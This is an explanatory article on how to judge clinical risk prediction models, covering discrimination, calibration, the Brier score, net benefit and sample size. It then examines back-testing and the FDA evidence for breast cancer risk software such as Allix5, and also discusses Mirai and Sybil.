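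*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million UK patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The NICE Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20% or more, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore mean offering treatment to nearly twice as many men.

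The AUC also depends on who is in the sample. If another practice scored only women like those in the 2% and 5% rows, perhaps because it sees mainly women with a family history, the AUC would be 0.64. The software and the women's risks would be the same, but the sample would not include the easy comparisons with the 1% group. For reasons like this, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues advise against comparing models on results from different datasets.

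When an event is rare, the AUC can look good even if most of the people a model flags never have the event. Some researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every cut-off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reject this alternative, arguing that it has no clear interpretation, ignores the people the model correctly does not flag, and changes with the frequency of the disease. The practice can instead report how many women with a given score stayed well, which is easier to understand than another area under a curve. In the table, 929 of the 1,000 women with a score of 5% stayed well, which cannot be worked out from the AUC of 0.71.

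### The calibration plot and the two numbers that summarise it

A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. If the predictions are right, the points lie on the diagonal. In the invented table, the points are 1% predicted against 0.8% observed, 2% against 2.2%, and 5% against 7.1%. The line through them starts below the diagonal, where the software overestimates risk, and ends well above it, where the software underestimates risk.

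To compare predicted risks with outcomes, researchers either divide patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or draw a smooth curve through all the results. Grouping is easier to follow, but a group with an average predicted risk of 5% may include women with predicted risks of 3% and 20%, and overestimates for some women can cancel out underestimates for others. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues recommend the smooth curve with confidence intervals.

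Papers often summarise the plot with a calibration intercept and a calibration slope. Both come from logistic regression, a standard method that works with log odds, where log odds = ln(risk ÷ (1 − risk)). The method fits this line:

log odds of the observed risk = intercept + slope × log odds of the predicted risk

To calculate the intercept, the statistician holds the slope at 1 and finds the constant that, when added to everyone's predicted log-odds, makes the predicted total match the observed total. Its ideal value is 0. In the table it is 0.09, so matching the totals requires multiplying everyone's predicted odds by e^0.09, or 1.09. The intercept measures nearly the same thing as the observed-to-expected ratio but is harder to interpret.

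To estimate the slope, the statistician lets both numbers vary. The ideal value is 1, and the table gives 1.35 (95% interval 1.13 to 1.58). A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, too high for women at low risk and too low for women at high risk. A slope below 1 means they are too spread out, which often happens when a model has learned random quirks of its training data.

The slope is a poor measure of whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. Doubling every prediction in the table changes it only from 1.35 to 1.32. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found that of 40 recent papers that used the slope, 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Stevens and Poppe consider this a mistake.

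Predicted risks can be inaccurate even when the intercept and slope are both ideal. Suppose the three groups had 43, 90 and 37 cancers instead of 48, 66 and 71. The total would be 170, exactly as predicted, so the intercept would be 0, and the slope would be within 0.01 of 1. Yet women with a score of 2% would have 50% more cancers than predicted, and the other two groups would have about a quarter fewer. Only the plot would reveal these errors, because they lie on both sides of a straight line.

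The sign of the intercept is also easy to misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tested a model of diabetes in pregnancy on 160 women, 23 of whom developed it. The intercept was −1.83, and the paper concludes that the model underestimated risk, but a negative intercept normally indicates overestimation. The reported average gap of 34 percentage points between predicted and observed risk also suggests overestimation. If the predictions had averaged less than the observed 14.7%, as the paper states, the gap could not have exceeded about 29 points. Raising the predicted risks to correct for the reported underestimation would probably have made them less accurate. The slope was 0.56, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.09, so 23 cases were too few to say much about the spread of the predictions.

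Older papers often report a Hosmer-Lemeshow test instead of a plot. The test adds up the squared mismatches in the groups and gives a P value, the probability of a mismatch at least that large if all the predictions were right. For the table of 10,000 women, the P value is about 0.006. For a fifth as many women with the same rates, it would be about 0.48. Many readers would take that as a sign of good calibration, although the errors would be identical. Both Van Calster papers advise against the test.

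### What the Brier score can and cannot detect

The Brier score measures how far each prediction was from what happened, with the outcome recorded as 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer:

Brier score = sum of (predicted risk − outcome)² ÷ number of women

A lower score is better. A woman given a 5% risk adds 0.05² (0.0025) if she stays well and 0.95² (about 0.90) if she develops cancer. On average, no set of predictions can score lower than the true risks, so the score is useful for comparing two programs on the same women.

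The difficulty is that the score is small for any rare disease, and large errors barely move it:

| Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Observed risks of 0.8%, 2.2% and 7.1% | 0.0178 |
| The software's 1%, 2% and 5% | 0.0179 |
| Doubled risks of 2%, 4% and 10% | 0.0181 |
| The average of 1.85% for everyone | 0.0182 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.0185 |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a Brier score of 0.018 for a program that doubles every woman's predicted risk. A scaled Brier score is slightly more informative because it compares the program with the fourth row of the table, in which every woman receives the average risk. It is 1 minus the ratio of the program's score to that row's score, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The software in the table reaches only 0.016 because nobody can predict with near certainty which women will develop a rare disease.

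*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists five common errors. Two of them are treating a low score as proof of good calibration and assuming that a lower score always identifies the better model, even when the scores come from populations with different disease frequencies.

Statisticians also dispute whether the score is relevant to medical decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that it is in effect an average of a program's usefulness over all decision thresholds from 0% to 100%. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that this makes it unsuitable for clinics, where only a narrow range of thresholds is realistic. The 2025 paper accepts the criticism in part and proposes averaging over only the realistic range. For five-year breast cancer risk, a range of perhaps 1% to 10% would make more sense.

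### Time-dependent AUC and the concordance index

The AUC calculated above treats all cancers within five years alike. A time-dependent AUC depends on the chosen date, and a related measure, the concordance index or C-index, uses the order in which people have the event. (It has nothing to do with agreement between software and a radiologist's report.)

The same risk scores can give different values for the one-year AUC, the five-year AUC and the C-index. In an invented example, woman A has a score of 2% and develops cancer in the first year, woman B has a score of 5% and develops it in the fourth year, and woman C has a score of 1% and stays well. The one-year AUC compares A with B and C, who were both free of cancer after one year. A scored higher than C but lower than B, so the AUC is 0.5. The five-year AUC compares A and B with C. Both scored higher than C, so the AUC is 1. The C-index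 is the share of pairs in which the woman who developed cancer first had the higher score. This is true of A and C and of B and C, but not of A and B, so the C-index is 2 out of 3, or 0.67.

The five-year AUC measures what a five-year risk score is meant to do, which is to separate people who develop the disease within five years from those who don't. A C-index can mislead in either direction. It penalises a program for failing to predict which of two cancers will come first, which a five-year risk score isn't meant to predict, and it doesn't show how well the program would work over one year or five. For breast screening, the difference between the two measures is usually slight. The table contains 17,020 pairs in which both women developed cancer, less than 1% of the pairs that the C-index would use. That share could be much larger for a disease that affects a third of patients.

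Researchers can also calculate the Brier score at several time points and average the results. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) reports this average, called the integrated Brier score, alongside two versions of the C-index. None of the three directly measures whether the percentage a patient would be told is accurate.

### When some women leave early

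The practice can use the table as it stands only if it knows every outcome. If some women have left the practice, it replaces the observed share in each row with the survival estimate described earlier, or with the cumulative incidence if many women die of other causes.

Suppose that 36 of the 1,000 women with a score of 5% develop cancer in the first half of the period. At the midpoint, 200 of the others leave, and 28 of the remaining 764 develop cancer in the second half. The survival estimate for this row is 7.1%, which gives a ratio of 1.43, whereas a simple count of 64 cancers would give 1.28.

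The AUC, the Brier score and net benefit require an outcome for each woman, so researchers usually give extra weight to the women they could follow. In this row, 764 of 964 women remained after the midpoint, so each of them counts as 964 ÷ 764, or 1.26 women. With 36 cancers before the midpoint and 28 after it, the weighted total is 36 + 28 × 1.26, or about 71, which agrees with the survival estimate. The weights depend on the same assumption as that estimate, so if women with high scores leave more often, the practice should calculate the weights separately for each level of risk.

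The calibration slope also needs a fixed period. *Comparing predictions among competing risks models with rare events* defines it using the log odds of the event by a chosen time, so the same software may have different slopes at two and five years. Readers therefore need to know the period to interpret a reported slope.

### How many cancers a test needs

The precision of the observed-to-expected ratio depends mainly on the number of cancers. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, work backwards from the interval a researcher wants. If the true ratio is 1:

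standard error = ln(upper limit) ÷ 1.96

cancers needed = (1 − event rate) ÷ (standard error)²

women needed = cancers needed ÷ event rate

For a five-year cancer rate of 1.8% and an interval from 0.8 to 1.25, the standard error is 0.223 ÷ 1.96, or 0.114. The practice needs 0.982 ÷ 0.114², or about 76 cancers, which it can expect among about 4,200 women. For an interval from 0.9 to 1.11, which is a little less than half as wide, it needs about 340 cancers and 18,900 women, four and a half times as many.

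A small practice that has scored 1,000 women can expect 18 cancers. Even if the software is perfectly calibrated, the interval would run from about 0.63 to 1.58, so the practice could probably detect software that doubles every risk, but not an error of 20% or 30%. It can pool its results with other practices that use the same software version, or add women from several years. Otherwise, it has to rely on larger studies of similar patients and use its own figures only to check for gross errors.

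Even a large study can include too few cancers in a subgroup to estimate the ratio precisely. If one in ten women in a study of 18,900 belongs to a particular ethnic group, that group has 1,890 women and about 34 cancers. A ratio of 1 in that group would have an interval from 0.72 to 1.40, so the software could underestimate their risk by a quarter without anyone noticing. Even the wider target interval, which requires 76 cancers in the group, would need a study of about 42,000 women.

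These figures are for the ratio alone, and the slope and the plot need larger samples. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculate sample sizes for a model that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate, which 43% of them did. Sufficiently precise estimates required 347 patients for the AUC, 423 for the observed-to-expected ratio and 949 for the calibration slope. The practice would use the largest of the three numbers. In the breast cancer table, the interval for the slope is 0.44 wide. Narrowing it to 0.3, the width Riley, Snell and colleagues chose, would take about 22,000 women and 400 cancers if the scores and outcomes kept the same pattern.

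Many studies still choose their sample size by a rule of thumb. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more, based on how six models' results varied across repeated smaller samples from a large dataset. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found calculations based on simulated data more reliable than such rules, partly because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread.

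Riley, Snell and colleagues simulated 100 studies, each with far too small a sample (100 patients), using covid-19 predictions that were exactly right. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30%, so a single study could have made a perfect model look useless. The old rule is still a helpful warning, since a study with fewer than 100 cancers can rarely support a calibration curve. But reaching 100 cancers is not enough to show that the predicted risks are right for a particular group.

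### Whether acting on the score does more good than harm

A program can have a respectable AUC and fairly accurate risks and still not help anyone decide what to do. Net benefit measures how useful the program is for decisions. It is the number of people a decision helps minus the number it burdens, with the second number weighted by how bad the burden is.

Suppose the practice offers an extra MRI scan to women with a five-year risk of 3% or more. Choosing 3% means accepting up to 97 scans of women who stay well for every 3 scans of women who later develop cancer, or about 32 for every one. A needless scan is therefore about 1/32 as bad as an early scan is good for a woman who will have cancer. The formula uses that weight:

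net benefit = (true positives − false positives × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)) ÷ number of women

In the table, only the 1,000 women with a score of 5% reach the threshold. Of these, 71 develop cancer and 929 do not, so the net benefit is (71 − 929 × 0.03 ÷ 0.97) ÷ 10,000, or 0.0042. This is equivalent to scanning 42 women out of 10,000 who will develop cancer and nobody else. Scanning no one has a net benefit of 0, and scanning everyone has a net benefit of (185 − 9,815 × 0.03 ÷ 0.97) ÷ 10,000, or −0.0119. On these figures, the practice should use the software, because it has the highest net benefit of the three options.

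Poor calibration can reduce or eliminate this benefit without changing the AUC. With the doubled risks, the middle group scores 4% and also qualifies for MRI. The practice would then scan 4,000 women, 137 of whom develop cancer, and the net benefit would fall from 42 to about 18 per 10,000. If the software halved every risk, nobody would reach 3% and the net benefit would be 0.

The same calculation shows whether an error affects a decision. The original software predicts a 5% risk for women whose observed risk is 7.1%. At a threshold of 3%, these women qualify on either figure. At a threshold of 6%, the software would select none of them, although selecting them all would have a net benefit of about 12 per 10,000. A miscalibrated program may therefore be acceptable for one decision and harmful for another. Even when the decision is unaffected, a doctor who quotes the 5% to a patient understates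 her risk.

Because people disagree about the threshold, researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference". Researchers should get the range from doctors and patients before anyone sees the results. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit throughout that range than operating extensively on everyone or on no one.

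Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues state that intervals and P values for it contradict the principles of decision analysis, because a practice that has to choose today should take the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) makes a similar argument about the immediate choice. Riley, Snell and colleagues nevertheless set a target width for the net benefit interval when planning a study, even though Van Calster and Collins are among their co-authors. The two positions fit different situations, because a practice that can wait for another year of outcomes needs some measure of uncertainty to judge how likely it is that more data would change its decision.

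Net benefit also depends on the assumption that an early scan helps a woman who will develop cancer. The calculation cannot test this. If MRI did not improve outcomes, a program could have a high calculated net benefit without helping anyone.

### What a validation report should contain

*AI metrics taxonomy aims to standardise medical evaluation*, an article from HealthManagement, describes a 2026 catalogue of 207 measures for evaluating medical AI. A manufacturer that calculates many of them can publish the most flattering, so a practice should know which ones to ask for.

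The most specific advice comes from the STRATOS initiative, an international group that writes guidance on statistical methods for medical research. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues wrote its guidance on prediction models and published a journal version as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They checked whether each of 32 measures gives its best expected value when the predicted risks are the true ones, and whether it is either purely statistical or properly weighs the harms of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures met both criteria.

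Accuracy, the share of people whom a program classifies correctly, fails the first criterion. In the invented table, a program that predicted every woman would stay well would be correct for 98.15% of them. Selecting the 1,000 women with a score of 5% for MRI is far more useful but correct for only 89.6%. The same problem occurred with real patients in the ovarian tumour model, which had predicted too few cancers, with a ratio of 1.23. Correcting the risks brought the ratio to 1.00 and left the net benefit at a threshold of 10% unchanged at 0.44, but accuracy fell from 79% to 69%.

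The guidance lists four essential items: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the event. For the data in the table, the last plot would show that 48 of the 185 women who developed cancer (26%) had received the lowest score. A doctor should know this before deciding to screen low-scoring women less often.

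The observed-to-expected ratio is not on the essential list because it covers only part of calibration. Leaving it off is reasonable for a large study, but a practice with 80 cancers has too few to draw a reliable calibration curve. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues accept that small studies may report only the intercept and slope. For such a practice, the overall ratio and its interval are probably the most useful local result, but they do not show whether the risks are right at every level.

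The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it name every measure and plot they used and explain why, but they decide which ones to use. A paper can therefore follow the checklist and still describe a badly calibrated model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results.

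A practice should also ask which patients the figures came from. When developers test a model on people from the same population they used to build it, the observed-to-expected ratio will usually be close to 1, because fitting the model matches its average prediction to that population's event rate. A ratio of 1.02 from the company's own data is therefore weak evidence that a woman's predicted risk of 3% is reliable at another hospital.

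## Testing a risk score on archived examinations before adopting it

A practice can avoid the five-year wait by running today's software on old examinations whose outcomes are already known, which is called a back-test. For women who had a mammogram in 2019, the five years ended in 2024, and cancer registries have had time to record the diagnoses. The software is given only the old images, so its predictions use no information about what happened later.

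### How to run a back-test

The practice should include every eligible woman it screened in the chosen period, because picking cases changes the cancer rate. *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction*, a 2025 review, describes a study from Greater Manchester in which Romanov and colleagues matched three cancer-free women to each woman with breast cancer, so 788 of the 3,152 mammograms came from women with cancer. Matching is efficient for estimating an AUC, which was 0.62 for their model. But it can't show directly whether a predicted risk of 2% is right, because even accurate predictions would look far too low in a group where a quarter of the women have cancer.

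Eligible women are those for whom the manufacturer intends the product. The practice leaves out anyone who had breast cancer before the examination, if the instructions exclude them, and anyone whose examination lacks an image the software needs. It should count these exclusions, because software that rejects a tenth of the practice's archived mammograms will probably reject a similar share in use. If a woman had two mammograms in the period, the practice uses only one, so that it doesn't count any cancer twice.

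A practice also has to remove any examinations that the developers used to build the model. A model can learn details of its training images, so testing it on them overstates its accuracy. According to Rothwell and colleagues, Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston supplied about 210,000 mammograms for training Mirai, the academic breast cancer model. The hospital would learn little by testing Mirai on those images. Other practices should ask the manufacturer which sites and years its training data came from.

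Next, the practice links the women's records to a cancer registry, because its own files miss cancers diagnosed elsewhere. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) took a simpler approach with 114,229 mammograms from one institution, including only examinations with at least 12 months of imaging follow-up in the same health system. Cancer was diagnosed within a year of 864 of them (0.76%). This rule gives every included examination a definite outcome, but it excludes women who left the health system. Many more women would leave over five years, so it is better to keep them and use the survival estimate described earlier.

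Before anyone looks at the results, the practice records the software version and the limits it will accept. It then analyses the results by scanner and patient group as well as overall. In an invented example, a practice that screened 12,000 women in 2019 excludes 600 with previous breast cancer and 900 with missing images, and decides to accept an observed-to-expected ratio between 0.80 and 1.25.

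| Scanner | Women | Expected cancers | Observed cancers | Observed ÷ expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 126 | 120 | 0.95 (0.80 to 1.14) |
| B | 4,500 | 126 | 69 | 0.55 (0.43 to 0.69) |
| Both | 10,500 | 252 | 189 | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.86) |

The score fails overall, but only because of scanner B, where it predicted nearly twice as many cancers as occurred. The software may be misreading that machine's images, or the women examined there may have a lower risk for reasons that aren't visible in the images. Comparing women of the same age on the two machines would help distinguish these two explanations.

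### The objection that the images are old

A back-test on images from 2019 may not show how well a score will work in the same practice today. The machines may have been replaced since then, and the women who attend now may be younger or come from different communities. This is a serious limitation, because one of the four programs in Rothwell and colleagues' UK study ranked women noticeably less well on one make of machine than on another. A back-test cannot prove that a score will be accurate on a scanner the practice did not have at the time.

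The archive test still shows how this version of the software performed on several thousand of the practice's own patients. A bad result is hard to dismiss, particularly if it comes from a machine still in service. A good result is weaker evidence, but the practice can strengthen it by repeating the analysis for only the machine models it still uses. It can also run the software on recent images without waiting for outcomes. If the average score for women in their fifties rises from 2.1% to 2.8% in the month a new machine arrives, the machine is a more likely cause than a change in the women's risk.

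One advantage of a back-test over waiting is that no doctor saw these scores in 2019, so the scores cannot have influenced the women's care and thereby the number of cancers.

### What the FDA required of Allix5

Allix5 has the best-documented back-test of any commercial risk score. The FDA authorised it in May 2025, and Clairity sells it as Clairity Breast. The program analyses the four standard views of a screening mammogram, which must be two-dimensional images that come directly from one of two Hologic models, Lorad Selenia or Selenia Dimensions. It doesn't accept the synthetic two-dimensional images that many practices now compute from three-dimensional mammograms.

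AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* (2025) reports that the program works separately from the radiologist's interpretation and produces a percentage that can go to the patient. Doctors are supposed to consider the percentage only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram, and not to base a decision on it alone.

The FDA order created a new category, 21 CFR 892.8500, for software that predicts future breast cancer from images. Manufacturers must set performance goals in advance and justify them clinically. They must test the software on representative patients whose data were not used in development, and report discrimination as well as calibration "across the range of risks expected" in the intended patients. They must break the results down by study site, demographic group and imaging equipment, and show that the score is reproducible when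 the equipment settings or the woman's position change. They must include these results in the labelling and list the groups for whom the software may not work. The order also requires a plan for monitoring after sale.

Innolitics reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which describes how Clairity met these conditions. The company ran Allix5 on 77,511 old mammograms from 44,112 women at five sites in Georgia, Texas and California. None of these sites was among the 22 that supplied the 365,916 training examinations, so this was an external validation. Black women had 37% of the test examinations but only about 6% of the training examinations, although race was unknown for 30% of the training examinations.

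A biopsy-proven cancer within five years counted as a positive outcome, and a clear examination at five years or later counted as a negative one. Some women had neither, such as those diagnosed in the sixth year whose cancer may have begun before the five-year mark. Clairity gave these examinations a probability between 0 and 1 rather than a positive or negative label. For the calibration test, it used the Turnbull estimate, which extends the survival estimate to events known only to have happened between two examinations.

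Allix5's five-year AUC was 0.70 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.72). The FDA accepted a requirement that the lower limit reach 0.64, a figure based on the performance of traditional risk models. Meeting this requirement shows that Allix5 ranks women at least about as well as those models do.

Some of that performance came from cancers that were already present when the mammogram was taken. Clairity repeated the analysis without "current cancers", which it defined as those proven by biopsy within 90 days of a mammogram that the radiologist had not cleared. This removed 439 examinations, or 0.6%, and the AUC fell to 0.66 (0.66 to 0.68). The lower figure is more useful to a doctor, who sees the score after the radiologist has read the mammogram and mostly needs it for women who were not recalled. Even 0.66 may be slightly too high, because cancers that the radiologist overlooked remain in the data.

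### A calibration test in which a small P value is good

The FDA summary reports that Allix5 passed its calibration test with a P value below 0.0001, which looks alarming to anyone used to such tests. In the usual Greenwood-Nam-D'Agostino (GND) test, as in the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a small P value is a sign of poor calibration. Both the usual GND test and Clairity's version divide the examinations into ten groups by predicted risk and calculate:

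GND statistic = sum over the groups of (average predicted risk − observed risk)² ÷ variance of the observed risk

If the predictions were perfect, the statistic would average 10 and would exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. For Allix5 it was 21.7, which gives a P value of about 0.017 in the usual test and would count as evidence of miscalibration. With 77,511 examinations, though, such a test can detect errors too small to matter to any patient.

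Clairity therefore set a tolerance for each group in advance and instead tested the hypothesis that every group missed by exactly its tolerance. Under that hypothesis, the statistic would average about 131 and a result as low as 21.7 would be extremely unlikely, so the small P value is evidence that the errors are, on average, within the tolerance.

This version of the test puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as the results for women with breast implants show. These women had only 1,738 examinations, and their statistic was 5.5. The usual test would give a P value of about 0.86, which is no evidence of error. Clairity's test gave a P value of 0.115, above the 0.025 limit for passing, because so small a sample cannot rule out large errors. The label therefore carries a warning that effectiveness has not been demonstrated in these women.

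The test has a weakness too. It judges the ten groups together, so good results in nine can make up for a bad one. When Clairity left out the current cancers, the statistic rose to 95.3. About 142 would be expected if every group were at its limit, and the P value was 0.017, so Allix5 passed again, but narrowly. The decision summary gives the risks in each group, some of which appear here:

| Group, from lowest to highest score | Predicted risk | Observed risk, without current cancers |
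|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 1.41% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 1.68% | 1.80% |
| 5 | 1.99% | 2.34% |
| 7 | 2.89% | 2.74% |
| 9 | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| 10 | 8.65% | 5.73% |

The highest group contributes more than 80 of the 95 points. In the other nine groups together, the observed risk was within 2% of the prediction, but in the highest group the software overestimated the risk by half. When current cancers were included, the highest group's predicted risk of 9.05% was close to the observed 9.19%, so the high scores seem to partly reflect tumours that radiologists were about to find.

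The FDA accepted this on the grounds that guidelines already recommend extra care well below 5%, so an exaggerated high score may not change what a doctor does. It required a warning that scores above 5%, particularly those above 10%, may greatly overestimate the risk. The FDA's position is reasonable when the score is used to decide on an MRI scan, but it is less reassuring for a woman told her risk is 9% when the risk among women with clear mammograms and similar scores was probably nearer 6%.

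A practice that wants to rely on the test should ask Clairity how large the tolerances were, since larger tolerances make the test easier to pass.

### Where the evidence for Allix5 is thin

With all cancers included, calibration passed in 9 of the 13 subgroups of women in the summary's tables. Without the current cancers, it passed in only two, White women and women examined on the Selenia Dimensions.

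| Women, without current cancers | Examinations | AUC (95% interval) | Calibration P value (below 0.025 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34,521 | 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) | 0.021 |
| Black | 28,761 | 0.63 (0.59 to 0.66) | 0.59 |
| Hispanic | 7,589 | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.73) | 0.46 |
| Asian | 5,708 | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.77) | 0.58 |
| Under 50 | 20,091 | 0.64 (0.60 to 0.67) | 0.96 |
| 50 to 64 | 35,124 | 0.65 (0.63 to 0.68) | 0.20 |
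| 65 and over | 21,857 | 0.64 (0.61 to 0.66) | 0.77 |

Failing this test does not prove that the score is badly calibrated. The FDA notes that small samples and the number of tests may explain some of the failures. This explanation is plausible for Asian women but less convincing for Black women, who had nearly 29,000 examinations. Clairity had set formal goals for Black women and one other group because traditional models tend to work less well for them. Allix5 met those goals only when current cancers were included.

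For women under 50, the errors are probably larger than Clairity considered acceptable. The P value of 0.96 means that if every error were exactly at the tolerance, a statistic this high would occur only about 4% of the time. However, one such result among 13 subgroups could still be chance.

The AUC within each of the three age groups is also lower than the overall 0.66, presumably because part of the overall figure comes from distinguishing older women from younger ones. A doctor can do that without software.

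The cancer rate in Clairity's study may also be higher than a practice expects. Averaged over the ten groups, the observed five-year risk was 2.6% even after excluding current cancers, compared with 1.4% among the northern Californian women studied by Arasu and colleagues. Differences in age and Clairity's method of counting uncertain cases may explain some of the gap. If Allix5 predicted the same average risk for the Californian women as for Clairity's, 2.9%, its prediction would be about twice their observed risk. Nobody has shown that it would do so, and the images of lower-risk women may receive lower scores, but a practice with a low cancer rate has good reason to run its own back-test.

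### If the same woman had another mammogram

A risk score can be right on average and still change when a technologist positions the breast slightly differently. Testing this directly would expose women to extra radiation, so Clairity tried two substitutes.

The study first compared successive mammograms of 1,046 patients to learn how position and brightness typically vary. It then applied ten randomly chosen variations to each of 102 other examinations and scored the results. The intraclass correlation was 0.98, but the standard deviation of the scores for a single examination was 17.5% of their average. If that figure applies to a woman with a score of 2%, the standard deviation would be 0.35 percentage points, and about 95% of repeat scores would fall between 1.3% and 2.7%. The variations were also only simulated, and shifting, stretching or brightening an image cannot add breast tissue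 that was outside the original picture.

The other substitute used real images. Technologists sometimes take the same view twice, and Clairity replaced one of the four images with the extra image in 2,400 examinations. The intraclass correlation was 0.83 to 0.92, depending on the view, above the required 0.75. The score changed by 0.43 percentage points on average, although three of the four images stayed the same.

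Such changes matter most near a threshold. In April 2026, Clairity announced that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres whose guidelines are widely used, had added AI analysis of mammograms to its screening guideline. The guideline now classifies women aged 35 or older with a five-year risk of 1.7% or more as being at increased risk, and makes recommendations for them about supplemental imaging and risk reduction. In the example above, about one repeat score in five would put the woman with a 2% risk below the threshold.

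The 1.7% threshold also selects many women, since roughly six in ten examinations in Clairity's study scored at least that high. Calibration near that level was fairly good, with an observed risk of 1.80% where the software predicted 1.68%. But the new criterion starts at age 35, and the calibration evidence is worst for women under 50.

The NCCN criterion refers to invasive cancer, according to the Korean newspaper Money Today (머니투데이, 2026), but Clairity's study counted biopsy-proven breast cancer, which may include DCIS. About 17% of the cancers in Arasu and colleagues' study were DCIS. With that share, a score of 2% for all cancers would correspond to an invasive risk of about 1.65%, just below the threshold. Before applying the guideline, a practice should find out whether the software reports the risk of invasive cancer or of all breast cancer.

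### From authorization to the clinic

Clairity (2026) announced that the first patient received an Allix5 score in ordinary care in February 2026, at a Beth Israel Deaconess centre in Chestnut Hill, Massachusetts. The back-test will remain the main evidence until outcomes are known for patients scored in ordinary care.

Other companies have followed. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) reported in November that DeepHealth's Mammo Risk was the first five-year risk program cleared for three-dimensional mammograms, including examinations that combine them with two-dimensional images. This matters to practices whose images Allix5 cannot read. The Korean company Lunit applied for clearance of its own five-year score in December 2025 and was still waiting in May 2026.

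These later products go through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A practice can learn little about accuracy from clearance alone. NeuroXT's NEXT-Cue, which the FDA cleared on 8 October 2026, uses brain MRI, patient information and cognitive tests to estimate the five-year risk of Alzheimer's dementia in people with mild cognitive impairment. Inc. Russia noted that the company gave no accuracy figures in its announcement. A practice would have to obtain those figures before deciding what to look for in its own back-test.

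SimBioSys (2026) published more about TumorSight Risk, which the FDA cleared the same month. Unlike Allix5, it uses MRI, pathology and clinical data to predict whether an early breast cancer will return. The company tested it on past records of 2,129 patients from four US institutions. Patients in the high-risk category had 3.3 times the recurrence risk of those in the low-risk category, but this ratio doesn't give the actual risk in either group. More usefully, the company also reported observed five-year recurrence, which was 2.2% among patients with scores from 0 to 10 and 13.6% among those with scores from 58 to 100. The score is not a probability, so a doctor needs figures like these to know what a 60 means, and they may not hold for local patients.

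### Mirai and Sybil on other hospitals' patients

Independent researchers have tested academic models more often than commercial ones because academic developers release their models freely. Mirai is the best-known example in mammography. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that Yala and colleagues designed it to give consistent risk estimates on different equipment, and that in 2021 it reached C-indices of 0.76 to 0.81 on test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan.

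Mirai's later results were lower. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (2025) reports that Mirai had the highest AUC of the five AI programs in Arasu and colleagues' study, but only 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a traditional risk calculator. In the Swedish data described earlier, Mirai did much better on cancers found at the screening or before the next one than on later cancers. Arasu and colleagues included only women whose mammograms showed no cancer, so the fall from 0.81 to 0.67 is probably largely due to which cancers each study counted, and need not mean that Mirai works badly in California.

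Mirai was also among the four programs in Rothwell and colleagues' UK study. One of the four did worse on Philips machines than on GE ones, but the results are anonymous, so a hospital with Philips machines can't tell which program to avoid. There is reason to suspect Mirai, because its developers trained it only on Hologic images, while at least two of the others were trained on images from several makes of machine.

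Sybil uses a chest CT scan to predict lung cancer up to six years ahead. Its developers built it on low-dose scans without contrast dye, the kind used in screening. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) tested it on roughly 300 hospital patients who had a lung nodule that had not gone away. The one-year AUC was 0.67 (0.60 to 0.74), and the C-index over six years was 0.64.

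More than half of these patients had scans with contrast dye, which might have made the model less accurate. But among the 121 who had only scans without contrast, the AUC was 0.68, hardly better. A more likely explanation is that every patient had a nodule. In a screening programme, many easy comparisons between people with a nodule and people with clear lungs raise a model's AUC, and this group had no such comparisons.

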